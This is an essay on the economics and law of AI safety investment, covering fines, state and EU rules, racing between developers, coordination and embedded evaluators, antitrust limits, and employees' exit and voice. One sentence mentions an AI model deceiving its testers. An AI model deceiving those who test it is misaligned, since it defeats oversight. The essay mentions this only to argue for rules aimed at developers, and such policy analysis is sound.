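Better inspections allow smaller fines. With a 50% chance of discovery the fine has to exceed only $100m, while with a 5% chance it has to exceed $1bn. If only an accident would reveal the breach, the fine would have to be about $2bn, because the company could raise its spending to $160m and make discovery less likely. After a $10bn accident, it might be unable to pay such a fine. (These figures are illustrative, not estimates.)

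The table compares the $250m fine with the maximum penalties in three laws. The figures for California come from Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) and those for New York from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| Law | Maximum fine | Violations needed to reach $250m |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | One, if turnover is at least $8.3bn |
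| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | 250 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | 84 |

At the maximum American fines, a few violations would cost a company far less than spending another $120m on safety. An earlier version of California's SB 53 allowed higher fines, up to $10m per violation, and New York's original text allowed $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. At those levels, the imaginary company's fines would have reached $250m after 25 violations in California or nine in New York.

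The EU's percentage limit works better for large companies, but it is based on the previous year's turnover, which can be far out of date. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6bn would have limited a fine to about $138m. A fine of that size would deter the imaginary company only if its chance of being caught were above roughly 37%. If Anthropic earned revenue for a full year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, the limit would rise to about $2bn.

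These figures are maximums, and regulators may ask for much less. SB 53 also doesn't require any particular level of safety. The attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A company would therefore not be fined for writing an undemanding framework and following it.

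A proven violation can cost a developer more than the fine, since it may drive away customers and help people who later sue. Stop orders can cost even more. Anthropic earned about $184m in revenue per day in the third quarter, so suspending all its models would cost it $250m in sales in less than two days. Personal penalties are even harsher. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Such threats get managers' attention, but they may also discourage employees from writing down problems, and regulators may hesitate to use them.

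### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule requiring the imaginary company to spend $100m would make no difference, because the company already spends $110m. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can also do harm when two companies build a product together. In the paper's model, a developer makes a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it, for example for hospitals.

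Safety starts at zero. The developer raises it to g, and the specialist then raises it from g to a final level, f. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In a simple version with equal shares,

developer's profit = f/2 − g²

specialist's profit = f/2 − (f − g)²

Because each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 regardless of what the developer does, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Any safety the developer adds therefore raises the final product's safety by the same amount, and the developer also finds it worthwhile to add 0.25. The product's final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

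Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.4. The developer can stop investing, since the specialist will have to bring the product up to 0.4 by itself. The developer's profit rises to 0.2 and the specialist's falls to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule has reduced safety from 0.5 to 0.4. When the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has a similar effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of market, for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety. The problem is worse when the developer takes a larger share.

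Regulating both companies can fix this. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. A promise to do the same would not be enough, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer with only 0.125. Regulation prevents this, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

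Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not directly modelling competition and bargaining. The two models also make different assumptions about the business that adapts the AI. Tsoy's clients top up whatever training the provider supplies to a fixed total, such as 10 units. A minimum of 9 therefore changes nothing, while a minimum of 12 raises the total and gives the provider no reason to cut its contribution. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount whatever it receives, so the product's safety depends on the developer's investment until the rule removes that dependence.

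Which model is closer to reality depends on whether the business can make up for safety measures the developer leaves out. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't do much about an AI model that deceives its testers, or protect the model's weights from theft. Rules about such dangers have to apply to the developer, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. Rules that apply only to the businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, are more likely to backfire.

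### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce all these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether developers have reason to fear them.

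In the United States, most binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also protects some employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Injured people cannot sue under the Act itself, so enforcement will depend on the state.

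Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the Act closer to California's SB 53. One amendment replaced New York's definition of a large developer, which was based on computing power, with California's revenue threshold. Copying another state's law makes compliance simpler for companies, but it can also mean copying a weak penalty.

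Congress has not passed a comparable law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that the duty-of-care talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. President Trump had already suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, and he prefers voluntary measures such as the accord six technology executives signed with him that month.

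The November elections improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But they will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. Some Republicans support stronger rules. AP reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

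The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the bipartisan federal proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it in July with co-sponsors from both parties. It combines incident reports, independent audits and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state laws.

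Lori Trahan, one of the Democrats who wrote the bill, is now reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also override only less strict state laws, making the federal standard a minimum. The Senate draft, by contrast, would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. A weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws can leave the public less safe than no federal law.

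Other members of Congress want developers to be able to shut down their systems in an emergency, or want to ban superintelligence. According to AP, lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas to include or whether federal restrictions should override state ones. States may act sooner because Democrats won full control of six more of them in November.

### Whether rules have changed what companies do

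There is good evidence that direct orders change conduct. For example, the Commerce Department's order in June took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. This doesn't show that the order made anyone safer or led Anthropic to invest more in safety.

Political scrutiny can also change what companies do without a new law. Before its chief executive testified to Congress in early December, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips. The company was under pressure over exports to China and the government was tightening its export rules, so the effect of the hearings would be hard to separate from that of the rules and the bad publicity. The measure also concerned export controls rather than safety investment.

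The evidence about SB 53 is weaker because the law has applied for less than a year, and large developers already published safety policies and model cards before it took effect. The law also lets a developer put the required information about a new model in its usual model card. Publishing all the required documents in 2026 therefore doesn't show that a company did more safety work than before.

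A better test would compare what the same companies did before and after the law. Researchers could check whether model cards began to describe more tests, whether outside testers got earlier access, and whether companies delayed more releases. They would also need to compare companies just above and below the $500m threshold, because incidents and competition change all companies' behaviour, whether or not the law covers them. There may be too few companies near the threshold for a convincing study.

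From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to send the legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A rise in reports could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies were reporting more honestly. The summary will combine incidents from different companies and leave out their names, which protects confidential information but makes it hard to tell which companies have improved.

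### Small companies and useful work

Regulation can help large companies by imposing costs that their smaller competitors can't afford. If audits, lawyers and reports cost a hypothetical $10m a year, a company with revenue of $500m would spend 2% of it on compliance, while a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue would spend about 0.2%. Some people might take Anthropic's support for SB 53 as a sign that it expected the law to hurt its rivals.

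That suspicion fits SB 53 poorly, because the law exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100m to $500m before passing the bill, and trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. The concern is more serious for licensing, since a new company might have to pay for a long review before it had any revenue. The agency could charge fees in proportion to revenue and publish the tests in advance, but it should not exempt a dangerous model because its developer is small.

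Safety rules can also impose costs by delaying products. In the illustration, raising the company's safety investment from $110m to $230m brings society a net benefit of $113m. But suppose the system would bring society $40m of benefits each month and a licensing review delayed it by three months. If those benefits were lost for good, the delay would cost society $120m, more than the gain from the extra investment. The cost would be smaller if the benefits were only postponed, or if the agency ran its tests alongside the company's own. The objection is therefore strongest for slow reviews of products that soon become obsolete, and weakest for rules on models that could do irreversible harm.

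In Tsoy's model, requiring a moderate minimum of safety investment from the provider raises the industry's total profits, because the provider would otherwise invest too little. This holds as long as the provider's clients also do some training. A very strict minimum could make the provider leave the market. Neither result accounts for catastrophic harm, which might justify a rule even if profits fell.

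A company might also move to a country with looser rules. Moving helps less if the law covers every company that sells in its territory, wherever the company is based. To escape the EU's law, for example, a company would have to give up its European customers. Such a law doesn't work against a developer that keeps a dangerous model in another country for its own use.

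## Holding competitors to a common standard

Until binding rules cover every developer, a company that invests more in safety may lose customers to its rivals. If it tests a model for two more months, for example, a competitor may release first. The competitor has the same worry, so both may cut their testing even though each would prefer that neither did.

### How a race lowers safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this race to the bottom in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level from 0, where its victory would certainly cause disaster, to 1, where it would carry no risk. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.

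Suppose one company starts 0.2 ahead of its only rival, and both know it. If the rival gains nothing when the leader succeeds, it will give up all its precautions to overtake. The leader can then stay ahead with a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival values a safe success by the leader half as much as its own, it has less reason to gamble and won't cut its safety level below 0.2. The leader can then stay ahead with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Halving the lead would halve the leader's safety level in both cases.

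These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Askell and colleagues expect competitors to take more risks when they are closely matched or hostile to one another. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Being open about safety work may therefore make a race less dangerous, but revealing who is ahead may make it worse.

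Competition cut the imaginary company's safety investment from $110m to about $41m when each dollar it spent also cost it a dollar of profit. Making it pay for the full $10bn of harm would then raise its investment to only $161m. It reaches the adequate $230m only if it bears all the harm and its rivals also keep to the same timetable. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

This argument depends on the value of being first, which may be lower than companies think. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for their makers.

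Safety can also help a company compete. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which responsible companies attract the best staff and others copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. But he is judging his own company's strategy, and he acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once, which is a poor bargain if even the most careful company isn't careful enough. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

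### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues say a company cooperates if it keeps its safety investment at an acceptable level while expecting others to do the same. It is rational to cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability that the rival cooperates. The company receives a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only the rival cooperates, and d if neither does. The company is therefore more likely to cooperate when it trusts the rival more (a higher p), when both gain more from cooperating (a higher a), when it loses less by cooperating alone (a higher b), when it gains less by cheating a cooperative rival (a lower c), and when both lose more if both cheat (a lower d).

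Suppose the imaginary company has one identical rival, and whichever spends less on safety takes a dollar of profit from the other for each dollar of difference in their safety spending. The table shows the first company's total cost, including its own expected losses from an accident.

| | Rival spends $110m | Rival spends $41m |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends $110m | $210m | $279m |
| Company spends $41m | $171m | $241m |

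(Illustration, not an estimate.)

If both companies raise their safety spending from $41m to $110m, each saves about $31m overall, and the expected harm to everyone from each company's system falls by half. But in a single round, each company saves about $39m by spending the lower amount, whatever its rival does, so even complete trust would not give it a financial reason to cooperate.

Repeated dealings give companies a reason to keep to an agreement. A company that cheats gains $39m once but loses $31m on every later release if the agreement collapses. If the rival notices, cheating therefore loses money overall when the agreement would otherwise have covered at least two more releases. The exception is a release that might settle the race for good, because a company that cheated then would have no later punishment to fear.

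The frontier developers of 2026 could all gain a lot from coordinating. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Coordination would let companies take that time without giving up their commercial position. Managers who think the danger is slight will see coordination mainly as a delay.

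Companies may also lose money from a rival's accident. Anthropic has told investors that one developer's accident could damage the whole industry. As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose the rival's accident would cost the imaginary company $1bn. The company's gain from an agreement then roughly doubles, from $31m to $64m, but its gain from cheating is still $39m. Shared losses therefore give companies more reason to sign an agreement but no more reason to comply with it, unless they expect to keep dealing with each other. The July incidents also did little visible damage to sales, so companies may not expect to lose much from the next one.

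The other conditions look worse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and that Chinese companies usually trail them by a year at most. A company that waits alone for three months could lose its whole lead, and an American agreement would not include Chinese companies.

Companies may also gain more from cheating. Amodei believes AI progress has accelerated since about the summer because models increasingly help build their successors. If so, a company that broke an agreement could use its better model to get even further ahead, and its rivals might never catch up enough to punish it.

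As for trust, the best evidence is whether the companies have kept the promises they have already made.

### Promises to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge would have protected the public even if no other company followed it, but a race makes such a promise hard to keep.

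A company gives up less by promising to pause only if its competitors do. One leading AI company, quoted in the legal publication Lawfare, said it would expect to slow down or stop for a time if its closest competitors did the same "in a verifiable manner". If every company made this offer sincerely and could check on the others, they could all stop together. Without a way to check, each can wait indefinitely for another to go first.

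In a September essay, Amodei proposed a way to break this deadlock. Developers would first admit outside evaluators, then coordinate within democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The Irish Times cites two people who say he also told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the effort. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding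 a model does nothing to prevent accidents inside the company that built it, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The replies contained no dates or limits, and competition continued. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic also kept announcing more powerful models, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out.

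On 30 November, however, Anthropic said it had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and will wait longer if it hasn't made enough progress by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

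Anthropic is also testing a rule that, for the first 14 days, it will not use a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable, though safety and security research can go ahead. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one, and it limits how quickly a lead can grow.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If so, a company can slow down alone, at least when it is rich and near the front. But he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic is testing. The difference may show roughly how much caution Anthropic thinks is feasible while its rivals don't have to follow the same rule.

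### Letting outsiders in

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works within a company and sees much of what employees see. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement about pace, because rivals and the public can't observe a company's training.

Anthropic named its first evaluator within a week of his essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1bn in this kind of work over five years. On the same day, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and should keep full editorial control. Accenture does not meet the first condition, because it and Anthropic already run a joint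 business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, is a stronger choice. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access by 15 October, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico reports that the team has six researchers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions METR's independence because Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, co-founded a charity that helps fund METR.

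Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports and removed only confidential information.

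OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under these terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

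Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

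Anthropic has largely begun to do what it promised, at least with METR, while OpenAI has done part of it. METR could still uncover a good deal under OpenAI's narrower arrangement, because it will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed on 29 September. Signatories to the voluntary accord pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. A common standard can make the least careful companies safer, but it can also give the others a respectable excuse to do less than they had promised.

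### What competition law allows

Companies may hesitate to coordinate even if they trust one another. In a newspaper report reprinted by The Irish Times, two people said developers feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Antitrust law protects customers from competitors who agree to raise prices or restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could look like such a restriction.

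American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, regardless of intentions or benefits. They judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the damage to competition against the benefits. A Lawfare article argues that good-faith safety research belongs under the rule of reason, and that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say so in new guidance. It also proposes that Congress create safe harbours to protect specified kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators for such guidance.

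Joint research on safety problems is probably the easiest form of cooperation to defend under antitrust law. Shared tests and warnings about newly discovered faults should also be fairly safe if the companies don't discuss prices, customers or product plans. An agreement on when to train or release a model is much riskier, and the Lawfare article on pauses describes a coordinated pause as the sharpest form of the antitrust problem. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. A company that decides on its own to slow down largely avoids the problem because it makes no agreement.

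The American Conservative argues that pacing would create an AI cartel that benefits established companies such as Anthropic. Some suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to delay products might protect profits without making anything safer. Companies would have a better answer if their agreement covered only specific precautions, let any developer join on the same terms, and left participants free to compete on everything else.

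### Making a promise costly to break

A promise has to be public and precise before anyone can enforce it. If a company promises "employee-like access", people can disagree about whether that includes messages and interviews. A 14-day wait is easier to judge, provided the company also defines which models it covers and what counts as safety research. Someone outside the company must also be able to check the training records and publish the findings.

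Breaking the promise must also cost more than it saves. The imaginary company saves $39m by cheating, so a larger penalty would deter it if its rival always found out. If the rival noticed only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed about $77m. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

Older industries suggest that a government usually has to impose the penalty for breaking a common standard. The American nuclear industry inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, while chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects on similar grounds to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside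 banks, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks.

Evaluators can't punish a developer that breaks its promise, though their reports could help customers, investors and courts do so. Developers could also create their own penalty. Each might deposit $100m with an independent body and lose it if evaluators found a violation. They would be wise to get the government's approval first, because cartels also rely on punishing members who cheat, and the arrangement could raise antitrust concerns.

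## What one employee's conscience can change

Employees can give AI developers a reason to invest in safety without waiting for a regulator or an agreement between companies. Frontier developers depend on people with rare skills. If those people dislike working on a dangerous system, the company may have to pay higher wages, work more slowly or lose staff, and it can reduce these problems by making the system safer.

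### From reluctance to spending

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished between leaving an organisation one disagrees with (exit) and objecting from inside it (voice). AI researchers do both, and they can also change how they do their jobs.

An engineer who spends an extra day looking for faults in a training environment raises the company's safety investment by a day's pay, and perhaps a day's delay, whether or not a manager approved it. A tight deadline can prevent this. Refusing a task is more disruptive, especially if few colleagues could take it over. Managers can concede more easily if the employee refuses one specific task, because they don't have to abandon the whole project. But they can also move the employee to harmless work and give the task to someone else, which delays the company by a few days.

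Objecting costs the company almost nothing, but it can correct a mistake. When the imaginary company's managers put the starting risk at 5% instead of the true 10%, they invested only $41m in safety. An employee who convinced them of the true figure would raise that to $110m, even though the company's exposure stayed at $3bn. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Repeating an objection that managers have already heard and rejected will probably achieve little unless they think the objector might leave.

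Someone who turns down a job offer makes recruiting a little more expensive, though the company learns nothing unless the candidate explains why. Someone who resigns takes away knowledge that a newcomer may need months to acquire. The loss is greatest in the middle of a project and smallest where many applicants have the same skills. A public resignation can also change the minds of colleagues and future recruits. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are afraid their staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people.

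A threat to resign can achieve more than the resignation itself. Suppose losing one researcher would cost the imaginary company $20m in delays, and she will leave unless it raises its safety investment from $110m to $180m. The extra $70m would reduce the company's own expected losses by about $50m, so agreeing would cost slightly less than losing her. The risk would fall from 3.3% to 1.7%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. For the threat to work, the company has to believe it, and the researcher has to be able to check where the money went.

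### Extra pay for dangerous work

Employees can also stay and ask for compensating pay, the extra money people demand for work they find dangerous or wrong. Suppose each of the imaginary company's 2,000 employees wants another $10,000 a year for every percentage point of accident risk. Each point adds $20m to the annual wage bill, which has the same effect as adding $2bn to the cost of an accident, since 1% of $2bn is $20m. The company's exposure rises from $3bn to $5bn, so it invests $161m instead of $110m and lowers the risk to 2%. The extra $51m saves it about $40m in expected losses and $27m in wages.

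If the company replaces half of these people with others who do not mind the danger, its exposure falls to $4bn and its investment to $139m, leaving a risk of 2.5%. And if only one employee minds, that person adds $1m to the company's exposure. This raises safety investment by about $33,000 and prevents about $111,000 of expected harm, a respectable result for one person's scruples. (These figures are illustrative, not estimates.)

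The pay has to vary with the risk to give the company a financial reason to reduce it. A company that pays everyone a flat $20,000 to accept the danger saves nothing on wages by becoming more careful. Employees also need to know how large the risk is. If all 2,000 employees think the risk is half its true size, they have the same effect as 1,000 who know the truth.

People do seem to want extra pay for work they find morally objectionable. In the 1990s, the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students to choose between writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society and for Camel cigarettes. At equal pay, nearly nine in ten preferred the charity, and they typically wanted at least 50% more to work for Camel. The choice was hypothetical, so the students gave up no actual pay by preferring the charity.

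In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber combined surveys of how immoral people considered different kinds of work with administrative wage data. They found that work seen as more immoral tended to pay more. Such jobs may differ in other ways, so the researchers also created a labour market in the laboratory, where they could control whether a job involved an immoral act. The immoral work again paid more. They also measured participants' aversion to acting immorally and found that the least averse were more likely to end up in the immoral jobs.

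This sorting can remove most of the pressure on a company. If 2,000 qualified people have no objection to the work, the imaginary company can fill every post without paying extra, even if most researchers in the field would refuse. If it can find only 1,500 such people, it has to attract 500 who do object, and with a single pay scale it would have to pay everyone the extra. Much of the economic pressure from employees' objections therefore depends on their skills being scarce.

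Employees also sort themselves between AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and later resigned, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a foundation where he had studied the risks of AI to help design Claude's character.

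When employees who care about the danger join a careful company, the company gains, but the public may not. Suppose, for illustration, that two identical companies each employ 1,000 people who care about the danger and 1,000 who don't. Each poses a 2.5% risk, and their combined expected harm is $500m. If everyone who cares moves to one company and everyone else to the other, the risks become 2% and 3.3%, and the combined expected harm rises to $533m. The moves could still reduce the danger if they let the careful company overtake the careless one, or if the careless company improved to win people back.

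### What markets and groups do to moral restraint

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany a choice between taking €10 and saving a healthy mouse that a laboratory no longer needed for research. If they took the money, the laboratory killed the mouse. When people decided alone, 46% took the money.

Other participants traded. Each seller had a mouse in their care and bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20. If they agreed on a price, they shared the money and the mouse died. In this market, 72% of sellers would accept €10 or less, and in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% would. The researchers would have had to offer people deciding alone nearly €50 to get as large a share of them to let the mouse die.

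Falk and Szech suggested that traders share the guilt, see other people trading and, in a large market, can each think the mouse will die anyway. But their traders also had several rounds to give in, while the people who decided alone chose only once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later repeated the experiment with new variations and attributed the decline to repetition, not to the market. Under either explanation, an employee who has to make the same moral choice every week may not hold out for long.

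In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber had groups of eight people decide at the same time whether to take money. If even one person took it, all eight mice died. Significantly more people took the money than when each decided alone about one mouse. If each of the other seven has a 46% chance of taking the money, one person's refusal has only about a 1% chance of saving the mice. Participants' stated beliefs about how likely their own choice was to matter explained much of the difference. The effect appeared again in an experiment about charity, and it grew when people repeated the task.

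A choice about €10 and a mouse differs greatly from a choice about a career. The group experiment also resembles a race between AI developers more than decisions inside one company, since a single developer that goes ahead can undo the others' restraint. Inside a company, managers can give one person's refusal much more effect. For illustration, suppose three people must each approve a release, and each has an independent 50% chance of rejecting a dangerous one. The company would then stop a dangerous release 87.5% of the time. The figure would be lower if each approver were less careful because they believed the others were checking.

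### "Someone else will do it"

Many AI researchers defend their work by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety researchers who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and that they could take part in enormous harm if they continue.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defence "if I don't do it, someone else will" in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his cases, a scientist uses it to justify taking a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Glover thought such arguments were harder to refute than they look. If the same weapons would exist either way, refusing the job saves nobody directly.

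Glover looked for part of the answer in side effects. A refusal can encourage other people to refuse, and compliance can make it easier for the next person to comply. These effects may be small, but they can spread. He had less sympathy for people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean when others will suffer for it. Bernard Williams, who had described a similar chemist two years earlier, put more weight on integrity. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that a theory which counts only results leaves this out.

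Glover also answered the excuse that one person's share is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one whole plate, each has left a villager hungry. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit did, yet they all still go hungry. Likewise, one engineer among thousands can't escape responsibility merely because nobody could detect the effect of their work.

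Economics offers a more practical reply, because companies don't fully replace everyone who leaves. When someone leaves the field, the shortage pushes up pay, which attracts some new people and leads employers to do without others. The part of a job that stays unfilled is

d / (d + s)

where d is the percentage by which employers reduce hiring when pay rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which the supply of qualified people grows. If s is three times d, the field loses a quarter of a worker for each person who leaves. If the skill is so rare that s is only a third of d, it loses three quarters. (Illustration, not an estimate.) Someone who moves to a competitor doesn't reduce the total at all, so it matters that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether.

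The replacement argument is strongest when many people have an employee's skills but few share their conscience. A safety reviewer who can delay a release might be replaced by someone equally competent who would never use that power. The argument is weak for a brilliant engineer who mainly makes models more capable. Such engineers can't easily claim that the company would do just as well without them when it pays them so much to stay.

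### Good motives that favour speed

Askell and colleagues write that motives other than profit will "rarely push against" responsible development. They may be right about the ordinary wish not to hurt anyone, but other unselfish motives can lead employees to support faster development.

The most important is probably the belief, which Fortune (2026) describes, that no rival will act as responsibly as one's own company. Suppose employees think their company would cause a disaster with a probability of 2% if it finished first, and its rival with a probability of 6%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 4%. Cutting some tests would raise the company's own risk to 3% but also raise its chance of winning to 80%. The overall risk would then be 3.6%, so conscientious employees would support cutting the tests. But if the rival's employees reason in the same way, the rival cuts tests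 too and its risk rises to 7%. The chances of winning return to 50% each, and the overall risk is now 5%. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic may each sincerely believe that theirs is the careful company, though they can't both be right. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. His resignation posts, as translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well and raced because they trusted nobody else.

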